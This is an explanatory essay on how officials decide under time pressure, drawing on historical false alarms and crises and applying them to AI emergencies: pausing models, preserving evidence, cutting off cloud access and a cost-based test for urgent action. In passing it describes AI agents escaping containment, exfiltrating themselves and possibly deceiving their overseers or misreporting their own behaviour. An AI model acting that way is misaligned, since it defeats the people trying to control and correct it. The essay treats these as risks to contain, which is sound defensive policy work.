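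Suppose that each report an official receives has a 70% chance of being right, and that she believes the majority. With one report she is right 70% of the time, with three 78%, and with nine 90%. The first few extra reports help most. But this assumes the reports are independent. If all nine repeat the same engineer's guess, she is still right only 70% of the time. Waiting for more reports also takes time, and Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that even an accurate decision is ineffective if it takes too long.

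People in a hurry also look at less of the evidence they already have. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which people decided how to share money with someone else. They looked up information an average of 1.39 times per decision when they had about one second to answer, and 2.17 times when they had about two seconds. With less time, they were also less likely to look at both of the available facts.

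The effect of haste on risk-taking is less clear. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments on about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. In one choice, Swedish students could lose 40 kronor for certain or take a 50% chance of losing 100. Some participants had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

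| | Answer within 7 seconds | Compulsory wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled to avoid a certain loss | 53.3% | 45.6% |
| Gambled instead of taking a certain gain | 60.8% | 67.3% |

An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system is choosing between a certain loss from the shutdown and a possible loss from leaving the system running. These results therefore suggest that haste could make the official less likely to order a shutdown. But Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, found the opposite effect for losses when people were told the odds, and no effect on risk-taking when people learned the odds by experience. The research is too inconsistent to predict which way a hurried leader would err.

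One of the Austrian experiments included a third group, who could take as long as they liked. They gambled on losses about 45% of the time, as often as the people with a deadline, while those with a compulsory wait did so 39.5% of the time. The wait reduced gambling, while the deadline apparently had no effect. More time may do little for a decision unless something makes people use it.

These people all decided alone, in seconds, about small sums. A leader in an emergency usually has advisers and at least a few minutes, but also far more to lose.

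### Experts who decide well and fast

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders, who have no time to compare a list of options. The commanders usually thought of one option, not the two that the researchers had expected them to compare. They imagined carrying it out, and changed it or moved on to another only if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because their experience let them recognise how a fire was likely to spread or when a house was about to collapse.

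*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting a fast judgement. The situation must contain reliable signs of what is happening, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Experts who forecast political events years ahead don't, and have done no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition and expected to disagree with Klein about experts, but they agreed on most points.

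In the first serious AI emergency, nobody will have had this practice. An agent's behaviour may contain reliable signs that it is escaping, but officials won't have seen enough escapes to know which signs matter.

The people on the call may still be experts in parts of the problem. An engineer who has isolated hundreds of infected machines can probably say quickly how to disconnect another, but she has much less basis for a quick opinion on whether a model is deceiving its overseers. Her confidence is a poor guide to which judgment to trust, because people can't reliably tell where their intuitions come from. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident, which could easily happen to five executives who have all read the same alert.

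### Six days in October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Most of the advisers he gathered that day favoured bombing them, and Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take the missiles out. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested a naval blockade that evening, but the group still mostly discussed air strikes.

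The government kept its discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days while President Kennedy's advisers argued. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The general who would have run the air strike could not promise to destroy every missile. On 22 October the president announced a blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the president publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

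Americans learned much later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads, including some for short-range weapons they could have used against an invasion. Bombing the sites on the first day could therefore have led to nuclear war. In December 1962, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had needed to act within 24 hours.

Some evidence suggests that the extra time made the difference. Shortly before his speech, Kennedy told leaders of Congress about the missiles. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright, who had only just heard the news, urged him to invade, much as his own advisers had wanted to attack on the first day. But more time didn't change everyone's mind. The military chiefs had the whole week to think and still preferred an air strike.

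The week also gave Soviet crews time to make more missiles ready to fire. Kennedy could accept this only because nothing suggested that a launch was imminent.

### Warnings of attacks that weren't happening

American leaders expected to have much less time if Soviet missiles were already in the air. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call about 250 incoming missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

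The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates these calls to 9 November 1979, when software simulating an attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Kimball (2019) dates them to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits the June alarm better, but Gates's explanation that a military exercise tape caused the alarm fits November.

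The June alarm came from a faulty computer chip that put the number 2 where there should have been zeros. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of an investigation by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), describes how an officer at the bomber command ordered crews to board their aircraft and start their engines, but not to take off. Meanwhile, officers at the command posts compared their displays. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the displays showed different numbers of missiles at different posts, so the officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

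Starting the bombers' engines was a good first step because it protected the planes if the warning was true, and the crews could switch the engines off if it was false. But a precaution can continue after the reason for it has gone. An emergency command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

The warning officers also had a lot of practice. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led them to convene more senior officials, and none led to a conference with the president. In one of the four, in March 1980, a Soviet missile's projected path crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officials judged the missile harmless within five minutes, according to the White House memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

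Low tension between the superpowers made officers more sceptical of the 1979 alarm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Low tension can't explain why a Soviet officer doubted the false alarm of 26 September 1983, which came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed none. He later said that he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

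On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones and broadcasters across the state at 8:07 a.m. The drill recording had contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The agency did not require a second person to approve alerts. Nicole McGinnis of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, told the Senate that a second person's approval would have prevented the warning. McGinnis (2018) adds in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

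Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false missile warning at 8:07 and told the governor about the mistake within two minutes. It didn't post a denial on social media until 8:20. The governor shared the denial four minutes later, and blamed his delay on not knowing his Twitter password (MPR News, 2018). The correction went out through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. The agency needed to be able to send a warning quickly, because a missile from North Korea would have landed in about 20 minutes, but it had no good reason not to prepare a cancellation as well.

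### The Vincennes and the Stark

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Some of them told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers recorded that it was climbing. He fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress had led crew members to misread the information they had.

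The USS *Vincennes* had a trained crew and some of the Navy's most advanced equipment when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so training and technology don't guarantee a good quick decision. The Navy responded by starting a research programme on decisions under stress. But haste can't fully explain the mistake, since the captain of a nearby American frigate watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

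He might have been wrong too. The year before, an Iraqi jet had approached another American frigate in the Gulf, the *Stark*. Its crew were tracking the jet but didn't defend the ship in time, and two missiles killed 37 of them. Every American captain in the Gulf knew about this, which made waiting seem more dangerous.

### A shoot-down order that arrived too late

On 11 September 2001, American leaders decided within seconds to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the decision had no effect on the attacks. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reconstructed what happened with United 93, the fourth hijacked plane.

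| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:28 | Hijackers probably take over the aircraft |
| 9:34 | Aviation agency's headquarters learns of the hijacking |
| 9:49 | An agency control centre asks headquarters whether to request fighters |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes after its passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | Military air defenders first hear of the hijacking |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorises fighters to shoot |
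| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the regional air defence centre |
| 10:42 | The first pilots with permission to shoot take off |

Cheney's chief of staff said the decision took about as long as a baseball batter takes to decide to swing, but the aircraft had already crashed by then. The aviation agency had known about the hijacking for 29 minutes before the crash, and nobody at its headquarters asked the military for help. When the agency's control centre raised the question, a headquarters official replied that "everybody just left the room".

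The order then took at least 16 minutes to reach the air defence centre. Commanders there didn't pass it on to the fighters already over Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Cheney believed those pilots had permission to shoot. The pilots who did have permission came from another base, and neither he nor the president knew they were flying.

A faster chain of command would also have passed on mistakes faster. At about 10:30, officials with Cheney heard that another hijacked aircraft was 5 to 10 miles away, and he again told the military to shoot. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter. Earlier that morning, fighters had taken off to intercept an airliner that had already hit the World Trade Center.

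Bad judgement and late orders need different remedies, and fixing one can make the other worse. An independent check catches mistakes but takes time. A short, well-tested line of communication to the people who will act saves time but doesn't show whether the order is right. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 reached phones within seconds, which made an employee's mistake worse.

The order to land every civilian aircraft that morning avoided most of these difficulties. Ben Sliney, the aviation agency's national operations manager, gave it himself at 9:42 to people who already knew how to land aircraft. The order would have done little harm even if the attacks had already ended.

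### What the famous cases leave out

A list of famous crises makes quick decisions look worse than they are, because good quick decisions rarely become famous. People remember the *Vincennes* shootdown but forget the warning that officers correctly dismissed in five minutes, as well as the sound decisions that firefighters, nurses and pilots make in a hurry every day.

The missile alarms have the opposite bias. No real attack came, so the officer who doubted the warning was always right. We can't learn from these cases how many real attacks a sceptical officer would have missed. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. The officer who took their report assumed the aircraft were American bombers and told the operators not to worry.

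A fairer test would cover every urgent warning in a control room's log over several years, including how long people spent on each one, what they decided and whether they were right. The 147 missile conferences are a partial record of this kind, but none involved a real attack. AI companies could keep a similar record of their own alerts, including those that staff dismissed.

### A call at night

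Suppose warning software alerts an official at 2 a.m. that an AI system may be out of control. The software detects 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary nights. If a real emergency happens on one night in 1,000, there is only about a 9% chance that this is one, because ordinary nights are so much more common.

A second warning from an independent system of the same quality would raise the chance to about 91%. But if the second system reads the same faulty log as the first, the chance stays near 9%. The official should therefore ask where each report came from before asking how confident people are. In June 1980, officers asked much the same question and realised that the reported missiles appeared only in data from one communications line.

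A first report can also be too reassuring. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop their test. Officials should ask for an independent check of reassuring reports too.

The official can act without being sure. With a 9% chance of an emergency, an hour's pause is justified if it would prevent more than about 11 times as much harm in a real emergency as the pause itself causes. Pausing one company's agents and saving a copy of their activity could easily meet that standard. Destroying the system or cutting power to a city does much more harm and is hard to undo, so the case for it has to be much stronger. If the independent check can finish within the hour, the pause gives the official time to find out whether anything more drastic is necessary.

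Some steps that look reversible can't be fully undone. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the danger of such errors, and journalists later asked whether one side's precautions could trigger the other's. A government that announces an AI emergency can withdraw the announcement an hour later, but by then other governments and frightened citizens may have acted on it. If quietly pausing the system will contain it, the public statement can usually wait for the second report.

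## Which actions need hours and which can wait

After pausing a suspicious AI system, an official still has to decide which other actions are urgent. She could trace the agent's owner, warn possible victims, ask a cloud company to cut the agent off, or call for new laws. She can't do all of this in the first hour, and some of it would go worse if rushed.

Security teams face a smaller version of this problem after every break-in. The standard American advice for them is NIST Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions.

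### From six functions to three phases

Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation. An organisation sets its policies, learns where its risks are and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. (China's emergency framework divides similar work into preventing, warning, responding and recovering, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.)

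An official who wants to know what is urgent can reduce all this to containment, investigation and remediation.

| NIST function | Work | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find suspicious events and decide whether they amount to an incident | Investigation |
| Respond | Stop the incident from spreading | Containment |
| Respond | Establish what happened, why, and how far it reached | Investigation |
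| Respond | Remove malicious software and close the ways in | Remediation |
| Recover | Restore systems and confirm that they work normally | Remediation |
| Govern, Identify, Protect | Change policies and safeguards after the incident | Remediation |

Containment is usually urgent, because the harm continues until somebody stops it. Investigators have to save evidence quickly but can often take weeks to interpret it. Remediation can mostly wait, as long as containment holds.

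The phases can overlap. NIST's 2012 edition drew them as a cycle, with lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that most incidents at that time were narrow and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. Some actions also belong to two phases. For example, cancelling a stolen password keeps an intruder out immediately and is also part of the repair.

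### Shutting down without destroying the evidence

Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold running programs and decrypted passwords. Disconnecting it from the network stops most outside harm and leaves the memory intact. If the machine isn't damaging anything locally, engineers should disconnect it first and copy what they need before switching it off.

Operators have more evidence to copy after a control incident involving an AI agent than after an ordinary cyberattack. As NIST, NSA and CISA point out, the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target, so the model is evidence too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists what the agencies' October 2026 guidance asks operators to keep, including the model weights, copies saved during training, and actions that the controls rejected. Rejected actions can show what the agent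 was attempting, even though they did no harm.

One precaution the agencies recommend, running agents on single-use machines, makes it harder to preserve evidence because operators normally discard these machines after each task. An operator that follows this advice has to make its software save a copy of each machine before discarding it, or an automatic shutdown could erase the best record of what happened.

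Investigators sometimes want to delay containment. Some organisations redirect intruders into a sealed environment to watch them. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, because an intruder may gain more access in the meantime, and they advise consulting lawyers first.

Too little investigation can also undo containment. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may leave an incident running on machines that nobody checked. For example, OpenAI took a hijacked server offline on 5 July, and agents reached the internet from the rebuilt server three days later.

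Evidence also disappears through routine deletion. Parnes urges possible victims to keep their own access records long enough to cover delays of more than two months, like those in 2026. After such a delay, a business that deletes its records after 30 days would have none left to examine. He also advises storing records where an agent can't alter them, and treating an agent's account of its own behaviour as a claim to check. But records of prompts and tool use can contain sensitive information, a concern that participants raised at NIST's workshop, according to MeriTalk. Companies can decide before an incident which records to keep and who may read them.

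### A test for acting within hours

A government has good reason to act within hours if four things are true:

1. The harm is still growing.
2. The action would reduce the harm before its response window closes.
3. Nobody else can and will take the action in time.
4. The expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected loss from acting in error.

An operator can use the same test without the third part. Lost evidence counts as harm because investigators may need it to prevent the next incident.

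The fourth part can be written as an inequality:

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, *D* is the harm that officials avoid by acting at once if it is true, and *C* is the loss from acting at once if it is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, waiting a day for better evidence would allow another $1 billion of harm. Officials could order a one-day halt, which would cost $50 million, or destroy the model, which is worth $5 billion.

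| Action | *D* | *C* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from error | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the model for a day | $1 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $45 million | Yes |
| Destroy the model | $1 billion | $5 billion | $100 million | $4.5 billion | No |
| Halt the model after the harm is complete | $0 | $50 million | $0 | $45 million | No |

The halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 5%. Destroying the model would require a chance above 83%, and even that threshold is too low. The inequality leaves out the losses from acting on a true alarm, on the assumption that officials would have to take the same action later anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a halt. But if a halt would stop the harm, nobody needs to destroy the model, so *D* for destroying it is close to zero.

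Once the harm is complete, *D* is zero and acting quickly achieves nothing, even if officials are certain the alarm is correct. For example, the thief's transfer may have finished, or the agent may have deleted the last file. Officials should then check whether another harm is still growing, such as the danger to the next victim, and apply the test to that.

*D* also depends on how long officials would have to wait. If the harm grows by $1 billion a day, it grows by about $42 million an hour. If engineers can check the alarm within an hour, waiting for them has an expected loss of about $4 million, far less than the $45 million from a needless day-long halt. Halting the system only during the check would be better still, costing about $2 million if the system could restart immediately.

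An official could pass the fourth part by imagining a larger disaster. If *D* is $10 trillion, the one-day halt passes even when the chance of a real emergency is only one in 200,000. The other three parts limit this by requiring her to explain what is growing now, how the order would slow it and why the operator can't do that itself. For the most extreme measures, such as shutting down power grids, Gruetzemacher wants extremely high-confidence verification, and he doubts anyone could obtain it quickly.

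### Twelve actions

The time windows below are estimates. They are least certain for seizure, retaliation, surveillance and licensing, because NIST wrote its guidance for organisations, which don't have these powers.

| Action | Phase | Useful window | Who can act | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect affected systems | Containment | Seconds to hours, while the harm spreads | Operator, or a victim on its own network | Yes, apart from the lost service |
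| Revoke stolen credentials | Containment | Minutes, until the intruder creates new ones | Operator, victim and their suppliers | Yes, by issuing replacements |
| Preserve logs | Investigation | Minutes to months, until deletion | Operator and victims, or government by order | Yes, by deleting the copies |
| Order a reluctant operator to halt | Containment | Hours to days, while its system does harm | Government | Mostly, but lost business may not return |
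| Ask cloud providers to cut access | Containment | Hours, until the agent or thief has machines elsewhere | Operator or victim can ask; government can compel | Yes, apart from the interruption |
| Warn likely targets | Containment | Hours to weeks, until an attack reaches them | Operator, security companies or government | Partly, with a correction |
| Make public statements | Depends on the content | Hours if people can protect themselves, otherwise days | Operator or government | Partly, with a correction |
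| Attribute the incident | Investigation | Hours to find the system, weeks or months to prove blame | Operators, victims and intelligence agencies | Partly, unless somebody has acted on it |
| Seize a company's computers | Containment or investigation | Usually days; hours if evidence is about to disappear | Police, usually with a warrant | Partly, by returning them |
| Retaliate | Remediation | Weeks or longer | Government | No |
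| Widen surveillance | Investigation or remediation | Months | Legislature and courts | Partly, but lost privacy doesn't return |
| Create licensing rules | Remediation | Months | Legislature or regulator | Yes, but slowly |

Supporters of all three positions could accept the rows on disconnecting systems, revoking credentials and preserving logs. These actions are urgent, require few resources and are mostly reversible, and the operator or victim can take them without permission.

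A government may need to intervene if an operator seems likely to delete its logs. An order to preserve them would do very little harm if the suspicion were wrong, so it passes the fourth part on weak evidence. American law already requires companies that carry or store other people's communications to keep existing records for 90 days when an official asks. Officials who aren't yet sure enough to order a halt could start with a preservation order.

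### Ordering a reluctant operator to halt

The three positions disagree most about compelled halts. The best argument for them holds even if executives aren't reckless. In the invented example, the company bears nearly all of the $50 million cost of a halt, but most of the $1 billion of harm would fall on other people. If the company would pay for only 5% of that harm, its expected loss is $5 million from waiting and $45 million from a needless halt. It would rationally keep the model running, even though society as a whole would expect to lose more from waiting than from halting.

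People who trust operators can argue that the law should make the company pay for all the harm. The company would then reach the same conclusion as the official, probably sooner, because its engineers know more about whether the alarm is real. This works well for moderate harm that courts can trace, but it fails when the damage would exceed what the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

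Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a different objection, telling Reason that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements instead of competing to exceed them. If he is right, giving the government power to stop incidents could lead to more of them. But this depends on how the requirements are written, and companies would still want to protect their reputations and keep their customers.

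People who worry about manufactured urgency would ask who estimates *p* and *D*, which mattered in the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The order arguably passed the third part of the test, because Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model. But officials evidently thought *D* was large, while it was close to zero if Anthropic was right that weaker models could give the same help.

The harm from that order was also hard to reverse, because Anthropic could switch its model back on but could not recover the 18 days it had lost. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' view that the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time to catch up.

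Officials' estimates would be easier to check if, before ordering a halt, they recorded their answer to each part of the test, including their estimate of *p*. If they issued 40 orders, each at an estimated 10%, about four should have answered real emergencies. If none had, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because accurate estimates would produce that result only about 1.5% of the time. Real orders may be too rare for this check, but drills that mix true and false alarms could provide the data sooner.

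A written estimate also helps officials decide when to lift an order. Suppose a day's investigation lowers *p* from 10% to 1%. Ending the halt now has an expected cost of $10 million over the next day, while continuing it has an expected cost of about $50 million if the alarm is false, so the official should lift the halt. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, with examples ranging from an emergency fix that must be removed within hours to a permanent one.

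Officials should also limit the conditions they set for lifting an order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, in which Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models". An agreement about future models is remediation, so officials could have negotiated it after Fable 5 was back online.

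### Cheap halts and expensive ones

The cost of forcing a company to suspend an AI system depends heavily on what the system is doing. Suspending a commercial model interrupts every customer, while suspending an internal test mostly delays research. Suppose that suspending OpenAI's hacking tests for a week in early July would have cost $1 million, and that the agents had a 10% chance of escaping. The suspension would have been worthwhile if an escape would have caused more than $10 million of harm.

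The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover halts to internal tests, which are less disruptive. It makes an exception for structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give officials their clearest authority over the systems that are most disruptive to interrupt. Including internal tests would fix this, but officials would then need enough expertise to tell a dangerous test from one that is supposed to look dangerous.

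The bill includes a way to make commercial halts cheaper. According to Anadolu Agency, developers could have to move services that rely on an affected model to a backup system or an earlier version. If this reduced the cost of the one-day halt from $50 million to $10 million, officials could justify the halt at a 1% chance of a real emergency instead of 5%. Switching to an earlier version would help only if that version didn't have the same fault.

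### Cutting off computing power

The case for asking cloud providers to act within hours is strongest just after an AI system escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", when the system is operating independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. Once it has copies elsewhere, cutting off one provider achieves much less.

Supporters of government action would want the government to have the power to compel a provider that refuses or hesitates, while those who trust operators would prefer an arrangement made beforehand. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting cloud and internet companies contain certain attacks automatically on a customer's behalf, and note that a provider may spot an attack sooner because it sees many customers at once. This works well when the affected customer has agreed to it, but doesn't help when the agent has rented machines under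 a false name. In that case, the provider may still be able to close the account under its own terms.

Critics of urgent action would worry about cutting off the wrong customer, so officials should ask what the machines are doing before they compel anyone to act. If the provider can do it, blocking a machine's outgoing traffic while leaving the machine running reduces this risk and preserves the evidence.

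### Actions that are easy to rush

Only part of attribution is urgent. Officials need to know quickly whose system is attacking so they can order its operator to halt it. They can take much longer to establish who is to blame. During the Hugging Face breach, it would have been valuable to know within hours which company was running the agents, but its degree of negligence would not have helped anyone stop them.

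Retaliation depends on knowing who was responsible, so it can wait too. Waiting a month to impose sanctions rarely increases the damage from an attack that has ended, while punishing the wrong country could start a conflict. A government sometimes has to disable an attacker's servers during an attack, but that is containment, and officials can judge it by the harm it would stop without deciding how to punish anyone.

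Public statements also mix urgent and less urgent information. A message telling people to stop using a compromised service should go out as soon as officials have reasonable evidence. A statement about who caused the incident, or whether it is over, can wait until they know. Nelson and colleagues similarly separate notifying the people affected from speaking to the media.

Police have good reason to seize a company's computers within hours if somebody there is about to destroy evidence or move the only copy of stolen weights. Otherwise, an order to preserve the data achieves much the same thing. Seizing the machines could prolong an incident, because it would take them away from the engineers who know how to contain it.

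Wider surveillance and new licensing rules fail the second part of the test because neither is likely to take effect before the incident ends. Even if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act tomorrow, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules for off switches, according to Broadband Breakfast. Investigators who need to follow one suspect agent or thief tonight can ask for a warrant that covers only the relevant accounts.

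An urgent order can nevertheless become a licensing system before anyone has debated one. Two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI warned this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". If a dangerous model comes out while lawmakers are still deliberating, as supporters of licensing may warn, officials can apply the four-part test to that model without first deciding how to license all the others.
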